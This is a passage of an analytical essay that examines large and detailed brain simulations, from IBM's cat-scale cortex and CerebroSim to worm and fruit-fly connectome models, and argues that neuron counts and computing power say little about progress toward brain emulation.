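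In the working network, the −1 is on the connection from B to the output. Shuffling the weights can move it to any other connection.

| Connection with the −1 weight | When the output unit fires | Correct answers, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| B to output (the working network) | When exactly one input is on | 4 |
| A to output | Never | 2 |
| First input to A | When the second input is on | 2 |
| Second input to A | When the first input is on | 2 |
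| Either input to B | When at least one input is on | 3 |

All these networks have the same number of units and connections, perform the same 12 additions, subtractions and multiplications, and use the same six weights. Only one of the six possible arrangements does the task.

Larger networks have far more possible arrangements of weights, and almost all of them are useless. A network with 784 inputs, 100 middle units and 10 outputs, trained to recognise handwritten digits, has 79,400 connections and typically gets more than 95% of digits right. If someone shuffled its weights, it would get about 10% right, the same as guessing. It would still use about 159,000 FLOP per picture, and none of the figures people usually quote for the size of a simulation would change.

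The example counts against size as a measure but not against fidelity, since comparing the shuffled wiring with the original would immediately show the difference. The shuffled network could also be retrained, so its size is still some indication of how much it could learn. This matters for hardware as a proxy because AI developers train the systems they build. Some large brain simulations have had random wiring and no learning, so they could not recover through training.

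### Judging a simulation by its behaviour

Chris Eliasmith, who builds brain models at the University of Waterloo, argues that a brain model should be judged by the behaviour it explains. In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* (Eliasmith, 2014), he objected that the large, complex models of the time showed no interesting psychological behaviour, which made them hard to compare with real brains. That year, he and a colleague proposed that modellers should tie large models closely to behaviour and be able to vary the amount of detail. They worried about projects that insisted on one correct amount of detail and expected interesting behaviour to emerge from it.

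In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith contrasts his own model, Spaun, with an IBM simulation of five hundred billion neurons, which he describes as a largely undifferentiated mass. Spaun has only 2.5 million neurons, but his group arranged them into about twenty areas that reflect the brain's known anatomy and function. It receives images through a simulated eye and responds by moving a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks, such as memorising a list of handwritten digits and drawing them in order. On that task it makes the same kinds of errors as people, and about as often. The researchers kept its settings fixed across all eight tasks, which makes it less likely that they tuned the model to fit each result.

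The IBM simulation had 200,000 times as many neurons as Spaun, but it could not see, remember or move. Still, Spaun does not show that simulating neurons leads to human-level intelligence. Its abilities depend heavily on a theory of cognition that its designers built in, and Eliasmith acknowledges that ordinary AI programs can do most of Spaun's tasks individually.

Behaviour also helps modellers decide which details to add. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that an explanatory model should contain only details that are causally relevant to what it explains. A modeller who has not said what the simulation is meant to explain therefore cannot tell whether another hundred ion channels would improve it, and has little to test it against.

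Judging every simulation by its behaviour can be unfair. Sejnowski observed that two rival simulations of the time looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like anything a cat does, since neither had senses or muscles. A real brain without a body would not show much behaviour either. Some projects also had goals other than reproducing behaviour. The Human Brain Project, a European programme with a budget of about €1 billion, aimed to build general-purpose simulators on which scientists can run many candidate models, according to Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), who all worked in it. Such a simulator can be valuable even if the first models run on it do nothing interesting.

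If the simulator is the product, however, simulating a record number of neurons is mainly an achievement in software and computing. *Why build a virtual brain?* considers a similar idea, that scientists who run such a simulation learn about the computer's performance and not about the brain. Critics of the Human Brain Project also thought it was neglecting Marr's higher levels. The Guardian's *The Human Brain Project risks becoming a missed opportunity* (2014) objected to the project's "singular emphasis on massive computer simulation" and called for more experiments on how the mind constructs its reality.

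### Copying a brain without understanding it

Marr's comparison with feathers applies to people who want to understand flight. Someone who only wanted a machine that flies could, in principle, copy a bird in every detail without learning any aerodynamics. The main argument for brain emulation as a route to human-level intelligence follows the same reasoning. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume as a working hypothesis that an emulation needs only detailed data about a brain's parts and rules for how those parts change from moment to moment, so nobody would have to understand how the whole system thinks.

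Chalmers argues that if the brain is mechanical, a computer could emulate it even if, as some people say, it does not work by following rules that a programmer could write down. If he is right, a sufficiently exact copy would have human-level ability, even if psychology and AI research had made no progress.

The builders of an emulation would still need enough theory to know which features of neurons matter, just as the designers of the photocopier had to know to copy the ink and ignore the paper's fibres. They would also have trouble finding the fault if the emulation didn't work.

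A method that needs no understanding of the whole may also give little sign of progress before it succeeds. Suppose a mental task takes 100 steps in a row, and a simulation gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

$$P = p^{100}$$

With p at 0.9, the simulation succeeds about 3 times in 100,000 attempts. At 0.99 it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.999 about 90%. A team could work for decades to get 90% of every step right and still have a simulation that almost never succeeds, then gain most of the ability from the last few improvements. Observers would have had little warning of this from the simulation's performance, and if they went by neuron count, they might have believed for years that it was nearly finished.

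Brains probably tolerate more errors than this calculation implies. Eliasmith reports that his group gave hundreds of versions of a related model a standard intelligence test, and that removing neurons, as ageing does, lowered the whole distribution of scores without destroying the ability. An almost complete copy might therefore work almost as well as the original. But his group removed scattered neurons from a model that already worked. An error in the rule for how synapses learn would affect every synapse and could do far more damage. How suddenly ability would appear therefore depends on which errors remain.

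*A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) argues against treating early success as evidence that a project will eventually succeed. Dreyfus credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this "the first step fallacy", and compares it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. Going from a million simulated neurons to a billion is progress toward human-level intelligence only if more computing can also solve the remaining problems, and it cannot solve the shortage of data.

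The objection shows that early success proves little, but it gives no reason to expect failure. Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI, or even that AI was possible. That judgement now looks wrong, given what language models can do.

A defender of brain simulation can answer that researchers could start with an animal whose brain is small enough to try copying in full. If the copy behaved like the animal, it would show that the method works long before anyone could apply it to people. In 2009, Ben Chandler, then a doctoral student working on brain models at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that as far as he knew nobody had yet created a synthetic nematode, a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Successfully simulating a worm's or a fly's brain would be much better evidence than simulating another billion neurons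 with guessed wiring. It still would not show whether human brains depend on details that the small animal lacks, or how long it would take to collect the data for a whole human brain.

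## What the largest brain simulations have done

In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a model of 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has. Other teams have since announced simulations on the scale of a cat's cortex or a whole human brain. The table below lists seven runs known for their size. The real-time factor is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity, so a simulation with a factor of 1 would run as fast as a living brain.

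| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1 quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) | 4.3 million |
| IBM's cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1.617 billion | 8.87 trillion | 100 to 1,000 |
| IBM's Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
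| Jülich and partners, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Varied with settings |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated |

The neuron counts do not rise over time. Izhikevich's model had more neurons than the 2026 model and about ten times as many synapses, and the largest network on the list dates from 2012. If neuron count tracked progress toward human-level intelligence, the field would have peaked that year. Speed did improve. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reports that Izhikevich's model took 50 days on 27 processors to simulate one second of activity. The Digital Brain needed as little as 65 seconds, though on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs).

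The runs also differ in how they represent a brain. A dash in the next table means that the main accounts of a run describe it as a test of computing and don't mention learning.

| Simulation | Neuron model | Source of wiring | Learning | Output compared with | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | Spiking neurons | Anatomy of cat visual cortex | No | Known brain rhythms | None |
| IBM's cat-scale cortex | Point neurons | Statistics from cat cortex | Yes | Recordings of brain activity | None |
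| Compass | Simplified neurons of a planned chip | Macaque pathways between regions, random within them | – | Nothing biological | None |
| K computer | Point neurons | Random | – | Nothing biological | None |
| Digital Brain | Point neurons | Scans of one person | No | The same person's scans | Predicting ratings of pictures |
| Jülich and partners | Point neurons | Random | – | Nothing biological | None |
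| CerebroSim | Point neurons | Probabilities from scans | No | Typical firing patterns | None |

Izhikevich's human-sized network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, regular oscillations that also occur in living brains. It was a simplified version of a smaller model that had many types of multi-compartment neuron. According to Acamedia's *Large Brain Simulations*, it kept the smaller model's anatomy but not its plasticity, the ability of synapses to change strength. This made the larger model less faithful than the smaller one.

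### Size and computer memory

A program normally has to store a target and a strength for every synapse, so memory largely determines how big a simulation can be. Size and memory were closely related in a series of IBM simulations led by Dharmendra Modha. The sizes below come from Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, and Modha (2012), in *10<sup>14</sup>*, except the synapse count for the cat-scale run, which comes from Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009). The last column is memory divided by synapses.

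| Run | Computer's memory, in terabytes | Synapses | Bytes of memory per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse cortex, 2006 | 1 | 50 billion | 20 |
| Rat scale, 2007 | 8 | 448 billion | 18 |
| 1% of a human cortex, 2009 | 32 | 2 trillion | 16 |
| Cat scale, 2009 | 144 | 8.87 trillion | 16 |
| Compass, first run, 2012 | 256 | 16 trillion | 16 |
| Compass, largest run, 2012 | 1,500 | 137 trillion | 11 |

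The computer's memory alone was enough to predict the number of simulated synapses to within a factor of two, so a new record in this series mostly meant that IBM had gained access to a bigger computer. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues wrote that the cat-scale run effectively filled the machine's memory.

The K computer run was also meant to test the limits of the hardware, a Japanese supercomputer, and of the simulation software, NEST, according to Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer Used to Create Giant Neuronal Network Simulation*. It took 82,944 processors 40 minutes to simulate one second. Each synapse used 24 bytes, according to Futurism's *For One Second a Supercomputer Mimicked the Human Brain*. That comes to about 250 terabytes for the whole network.

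Markus Diesmann, a neuroscientist at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, explained to R&D World that simulations need memory to deliver spikes as well as to store synapses. In the NEST software of the time, every processor received every spike and had to check whether it went to any of its own neurons. This took one bit of memory on each processor for every neuron in the network. That is 125 megabytes per processor for a billion neurons and almost 11 gigabytes for 86 billion, not counting the memory for synapses. Diesmann said a simulation on the scale of the human brain would need about 100 times as much memory per processor as the supercomputers of the day had.

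Simulating a different part of the brain can raise the neuron count without a bigger computer. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, but they have only about 85 synapses each, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). After the 2013 run on the K computer, another team used the same machine to simulate a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, almost 40 times as many as in 2013. At 85 synapses per neuron, the network would have had about 5.8 trillion synapses, roughly half as many as in the 2013 run.

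The largest network on the list by neuron count ran on Compass, software IBM wrote to simulate many TrueNorth chips before they existed, rather than to copy a brain. IBM was designing TrueNorth for the US military research agency DARPA, which had set a goal of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. The network had 77 regions, with connections between regions that followed known pathways in the macaque brain and random connections within each region. In *10<sup>14</sup>*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) simulated half a second of activity, which took about 13 minutes. They stated that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain, and that they had simplified neurons and synapses to make the hardware useful and cheap.

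Eliasmith contrasted this half-trillion-neuron network with Spaun. Modha listed applications of Compass, including character recognition and robot navigation, but he presented them as demonstrations of the TrueNorth design, not as capabilities of the largest network.

### The dispute over IBM's cat brain

In November 2009, Modha announced that his team had simulated a billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion learning synapses, which he said exceeded the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex. The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The model included sections of cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. Much of the model's wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of the cat's cortex.

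Modha's team gave the model an input shaped like the IBM logo and watched the activity spread. Modha reported that it spread much as it does in experiments on real brains, but cautioned that the model was not learning the logo. The model also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep or quiet waking.

Other accounts of the work were less careful. The announcement from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a partner in the project, called the simulation the first "near real-time" one of its size, though by Modha's own figures it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a brain. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009) also described it as significant progress toward a computer with the brain's abilities for perception, action and cognition.

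A few days later Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer calling the announcement a hoax and a mass deception of the public. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quoted the letter, in which he wrote that the model was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity. His main technical objection was to IBM's use of point neurons, which he said left out 99.999% of the brain. He also called the model's synapses trivial.

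Markram was right that the neurons had no branches, but he overstated how simple the model was. According to Modha, the neurons adjusted their firing rates over time, and the synapses reproduced four major types of channel and could change strength. In its treatment of synaptic change, the model was more biologically realistic than either of the later whole-brain simulations. Markram was clearly not judging complexity by neuron count, since an ant has far fewer neurons than the IBM model.

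The two men disagreed much less about what the simulation could do. Before the announcement, Modha had said, "It's really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function," according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009). He wrote that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks, and he hoped the simulator would help researchers find out.

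Sejnowski thought the dispute was about what it means to model a cat's brain. IBM's claim was accurate as a count of neurons and synapses, but it misled people who assumed that a model with as many neurons as a cat must have something like a cat's abilities. Markram's proposed standard, biological detail, would not have settled the dispute either, because detail doesn't guarantee fidelity.

### Fitting a whole brain to one person's scans

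The Digital Brain, built by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, came closer to testing a simulation against a real brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) started with scans of one of its authors. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The team gave each voxel a number of neurons proportional to its volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies. They estimated the probability of a connection between two voxels from a kind of scan that traces the brain's long-distance fibres. These scans don't show which way signals travel along a fibre, so the team had to assume the directions.

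Of the model's 86 billion neurons, 69 billion are in the cerebellum and have an average of 100 incoming synapses each. Most of the others average 1,000, while real neurons can have up to 10,000. These averages imply about 24 trillion synapses, half the published total, so the team may have counted synapses differently there.

Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a rough, delayed sign of neural activity. While the person being scanned rested, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the team had repeatedly adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses to make its signals follow the real ones. The close match therefore shows that the model can be fitted to the data, but it is weak evidence that the neurons are wired correctly.

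Lu and colleagues first tuned a model with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, then used the results to set the connection strengths in larger networks. The full model has 430 times as many neurons as the tuned one. Lu and colleagues reported that a larger network gave signals highly consistent with those of the smaller one, so this comparison could hardly show any benefit from the extra neurons. They nevertheless believe that scale affects how a model performs, both at rest and in tasks.

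The Digital Brain is also the only simulation on the list with a result from a psychological task. The person in the scanner looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was from 0 to 10. Instead of giving the simulation the pictures, the researchers adjusted the input to its main visual area until the activity there matched the person's scan, with a correlation above 0.98. They then let the activity spread through the rest of the model.

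Across the whole brain, the simulated signals had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real ones. The match was better in areas with more connections to the visual area, which suggests that the wiring taken from the scans carried some real information. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the person's ratings from their real brain activity, and applied it to the simulated activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings, enough to account for about a third of their variation.

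This is an achievement for a model of how activity spreads, but the simulation didn't judge any pictures. Its input already contained a person's response to them, and a separate statistical model turned the simulation's activity into ratings. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting scan signals provides only limited support for the model's scientific value. They also list missing features, including learning and the time spikes take to travel between neurons.

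### CerebroSim and the limits of more computing

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the usual totals for a human brain, on the supercomputer LineShine. It used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and included the delays that the Digital Brain left out. As in the Digital Brain, scans determined how many neurons each voxel had and how likely different voxels were to be connected. Each synapse had a fixed strength, drawn at random from a normal distribution. The team left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its rules across a whole brain.

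The scans supply very little of this wiring. The model has about 20,000 voxels, so a table of connection probabilities for every pair has at most about 400 million entries, or one for every 250,000 synapses. The rest comes from general rules about local circuits and from chance.

CerebroSim can regenerate its synapses when they are needed instead of storing them. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces numbers that look random but are fully determined by a starting value, called a seed. When a neuron fires, the program computes a seed from the neuron's identification number and a few other values. It uses the seed to generate the neuron's targets and the strengths and delays of its connections, delivers the spike, and then discards the connection data. The next time the neuron fires, the program generates the same connections. In a test on 144 of the computer's nodes, this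 method, together with a compressed index, reduced memory use to 21.8% of the usual amount.

The method works only because learning has not changed any of the connections. If experience had strengthened a synapse, the generator would still produce its original strength, so the program would have to store the change. The digit-recognising network described earlier has 79,400 trained weights, which have to be stored because general rules cannot recreate them. A human brain's synapses presumably hold much of what the person knows. CerebroSim has as many synapses as a brain, but apart from the coarse pattern in the scans, they contain no more information than the rules and seeds that generate them.

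On 18,432 nodes, CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, or 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Each node can in theory perform 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, so the simulation used

$$\frac{24.44 \times 10^{15}}{18{,}432 \times 120.6 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.1\%$$

of the available peak. This is not mainly a sign of poor programming. Processors reach their peak when they do many operations on each piece of data they fetch. Delivering a spike takes only a little arithmetic for each synapse, but the receiving neurons are scattered through memory, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

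Sending spikes between nodes is also inefficient. The average message was 357 bytes long, while the network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Each node ran sixteen processes, and each process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by bundling messages and by using the delays between neurons to send many spikes before the receiving neurons needed them. These changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication methods. Faster arithmetic alone would have helped much less, so a computer's FLOP/s is a poor guide to the brain simulations it can run.

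CerebroSim ran at 24 times Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed the right software, so a simulation that does nothing useful at this speed doesn't contradict him. It does show that computing power guarantees little without that software. The computation took about 48 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain activity it covered, so the speed doesn't show how much computing a real-time simulation would need.

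They give little indication of whether the activity was realistic. The paper shows the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, under normal conditions and conditions meant to resemble epilepsy. The normal network fires steadily, while the epileptic one fires in more irregular clusters. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between spiking simulations and functional MRI signals. They attribute it partly to poor models of how neural activity affects blood flow, and expect better models to narrow the gap. They also point out that no existing method records individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity at the same time. Without such recordings, it is hard to tell whether the blood-flow model or the simulated brain causes the mismatch.

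### JUPITER and the case for large networks

The largest simulation in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) had 230 million neurons and used 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The paper also estimated that JUPITER, a new supercomputer at Jülich, could hold 20 billion neurons, about 87 times as many, and 100 trillion synapses. In December 2025, some press reports presented this estimate as a network the size of the human cortex that researchers had already demonstrated on JUPITER.

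Leonardo's rules prevented a bigger run, so the team tested larger sizes by having four processes each build a share of a much larger network, as though thousands of others were building the rest. The team used this to estimate how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take. No spikes passed through these partial networks, so the tests could not show how fast a full network would run or how it would behave. From these tests, the team calculated that all of Leonardo could hold about a tenth as many connections as the human cortex. The figure for JUPITER extends that calculation to a machine with newer processors and almost twice as many nodes.

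The network in these tests had random wiring, so it is useful for measuring a computer's performance but reveals little about the cortex. For a more realistic test, Golosio and colleagues used a model of 32 areas of the macaque cortex involved in vision, with 4.1 million neurons. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. They compared its spikes with those from an earlier version of their software, which checks the program rather than the model's biological accuracy. Their method stores every synapse individually, so the synapses could in principle hold the results of learning, unlike connections regenerated from a seed. A full-sized version on JUPITER would be more valuable for that reason.

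Diesmann, who is one of the paper's authors, has argued that size matters scientifically because large networks behave differently from small ones. There is a good statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 independent inputs, and a modeller saves memory by keeping only 100. To preserve the average total input, the modeller has to make each remaining input 100 times as strong. If each of K inputs has strength w, the random fluctuations in the total grow in proportion to

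$$w\sqrt{K}$$

so they become 100 × √(1/100), or ten times, as large. The neuron may then fire at moments when it would otherwise have stayed silent. Shrinking a network can therefore change its behaviour even when the average activity looks right.

This problem begins to ease in models far smaller than a whole brain. Senk (2026) describes a model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. Because the model includes all the neurons and synapses in that tissue, researchers don't have to account for the effects of shrinking the local circuit. However, about half of each neuron's inputs come from outside the patch, so a modeller has to invent them. Simulating the areas that send those inputs is a sound reason to build larger models, if the modeller knows how the areas are connected.

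Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who helped develop the technique of regenerating synapses when they are needed, has replied that simulating a network the size of a brain is not the same as simulating the brain. His point is compatible with Diesmann's, since a full-sized network may be necessary to reproduce some kinds of brain activity but also needs the right connections.

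## What the most detailed brain simulations have done

The simulations that set records for size mostly used guessed wiring and had no task to perform. Other teams have simulated far fewer neurons and tried to copy a piece of brain, or the whole brain of a small animal, as faithfully as the data allow. A few have also tried to make their simulations produce behaviour.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

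In July 2009, four months before he attacked IBM's cat-scale simulation, Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built in ten years. His Blue Brain Project, started in Lausanne in 2005, planned to do this by adding biological detail. It began with a piece of rat cortex smaller than half a cubic millimetre.

The project published its reconstruction of that piece in 2015. The model has 31,346 neurons and about 37 million synapses. A human brain has 2.7 million times as many neurons. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE*, a later paper by another group that builds on the work, reports 55 types of neuron by shape and layer, or 207 when they are also separated by electrical behaviour. The record-size simulations, by contrast, mostly used point neurons.

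Nobody had mapped the wiring of such a piece of tissue, so the team inferred it. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* describes an algorithm that found the places where one neuron's output fibre touched another's branches, then kept only enough of these contacts to match biological measurements, such as the usual number of synapses between two connected cells. The resulting wiring was plausible for a two-week-old rat but did not reproduce that of any actual rat.

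The model's activity matched findings from brain slices and living animals. For example, it shifted between synchronised and irregular firing as the team varied the calcium level around the cells. The project later enlarged the model to about 4.2 million neurons, and in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) tested a part of it containing about 210,000. They imitated the flick of a whisker by activating some of the fibres that carry touch signals into the cortex. According to *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, the timing of the response in each layer closely matched recordings from living animals. This is a much stricter test than any human-scale simulation has passed, but it only tested how tissue reacts to a touch, in a model with no muscles and no decisions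 to make.

Markram's larger plan became the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project, and hundreds of researchers signed it. They objected to the project's narrow emphasis on simulation, its management, and its leaders' removal of much of the research on cognition from the core programme. After mediation in 2015, the project replaced its leadership and concentrated on shared tools for neuroscience. When it ended in 2023, it left behind EBRAINS, an online platform with brain atlases, data and simulation software. Neither the Human Brain Project nor Blue Brain, which closed at the end of 2024, had simulated a whole human brain.

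The fastest machine on the TOP500 list performed about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in June 2009 and about 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> in June 2019. Speed rose more than a hundredfold over Markram's ten years, so slow growth in computing can't explain the missed date.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, is a clearer test of whether a lack of hardware is holding emulation back. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the team first tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and traced the neurons by hand instead, using coloured pens on printed images. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

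Simulating the worm's 302 neurons needs very little computing power. At 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse, it would take about 1.2 billion FLOP/s. Supercomputers reached that speed in the 1980s, and any modern laptop exceeds it. If computing power had been the main obstacle, someone would probably have emulated the worm long ago.

OpenWorm, an open-science project, has been trying to simulate a worm since 2011. Its software covers everything from ion channels to muscles, and its simulated worm can crawl. But as its developers described it in 2018, signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not respond to anything it touched or smelled. The project still aimed to simulate how real worms find food by smell, seek a comfortable temperature and learn.

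BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, lets the simulated body send signals back to the simulated nervous system. It has 96 muscles and 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The simulated worm zigzags toward food much as a real one does. It had trouble moving forward when the researchers removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, so its movement depended on these parts of the simulated nervous system. But the team could check the electrical behaviour of only five representative neurons against measurements. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms.

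A wiring map shows which cells touch but leaves out most of what a modeller needs, such as how each cell responds to its inputs. Researchers have measured only a small share of the ion channels in the worm C. elegans, so OpenWorm borrowed values from other species. Most of the worm's neurons are also thought to signal with gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes.

Neurons can also signal outside the wiring by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on cells they have no synapse with. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of worm neuropeptides with receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted because of signalling outside the synapses. No simulation of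 the worm includes neuropeptides.

Simeon and colleagues tried to avoid these gaps by ignoring the biology. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Predicting further ahead would take recordings from more worms, and a faster computer would not reduce the number needed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from the rate at which more data improved the predictions that 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

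### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and its map is much newer. In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons based on the FlyWire data.

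Their neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire points, like those in the human-scale simulations, but the connections come from the map. When neuron *j* fires, the strength of the signal it sends to neuron *i* is

$$w_{ji} = s_j \times n_{ji} \times 0.275\ \text{millivolts}$$

where n<sub>ji</sub> is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* in the connectome. The sign s<sub>j</sub> is +1 if neuron *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took it from software that predicts, from electron microscope images, which chemical each neuron releases. The signal fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, while the receiving neuron's voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant of 20. A resting neuron has to rise by 7 millivolts to fire. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make that happen.

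The team fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar sensors would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. All the other settings came from earlier studies, and the team did not train the network.

Shiu and colleagues first tested whether the wiring mattered. With the real connectome, activating the sugar sensors made MN9 fire in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the network the same size, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. Shuffling also broke the small networks described earlier.

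The team then compared the model with living flies. In the largest experiment, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to extend. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 types also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87%, because only 14 types caused extension. The model correctly identified 10 of those 14 types with only one false positive, which is better evidence of its accuracy.

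Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were right. Excluding the large experiment, which had many easy negatives, 84% were right.

A few of the correct predictions were unexpected. Earlier work had suggested that the taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both points. The model also predicted correctly which touch sensors in the antenna activate a neuron that triggers grooming. Two groups of sensors connect directly to that neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses, but only the first group activated it in the simulation, apparently because the second also excites cells that inhibit the grooming neuron.

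The model's errors have identifiable causes. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real brain, the same inhibition can let other cells fire. The model missed the roles of two feeding neurons, one that probably works this way and another that seems to depend on neuropeptides. It also does not simulate hunger, learning or memory.

The tests also cover only a small part of the brain. The strongest stimulation of the sugar sensors made 455 of the 127,400 neurons fire. Shiu and colleagues showed that a good wiring map and very simple model neurons can reproduce signaling along short routes from a sense organ to a muscle. It is still an open question whether the same method would reproduce navigation or courtship.

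### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. A display of flickering neurons accompanied it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had built. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory events from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body.

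| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain's response to taste and to dust on the antennae | Computed from the connectome |
| Activity in the visual system | Computed by a separate model based on the connectome, but with little influence on what the fly did |
| Choice of output neurons that control the body | Picked by hand, a few out of more than 1,000 |
| How strongly each output neuron affects speed or turning | Set by hand |
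| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord | Not simulated |
| Hunger, learning and hormones | Largely missing |

The brain model therefore chose among a few actions, and the body's own software carried them out. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "forward" into coordinated steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published about two weeks later, points out that a short script could have chosen the actions: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. With that script, the video would have looked much the same.

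Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, then used deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements that made the fly walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, thought any random network connected this way might produce a walking fly.

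The Transmitter also reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes links set by hand and walking controllers trained by imitation. Brunton's experiment may therefore not copy Eon's method exactly. It still shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain if the rest of the system can produce the walking. Shiu partly agreed, and told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

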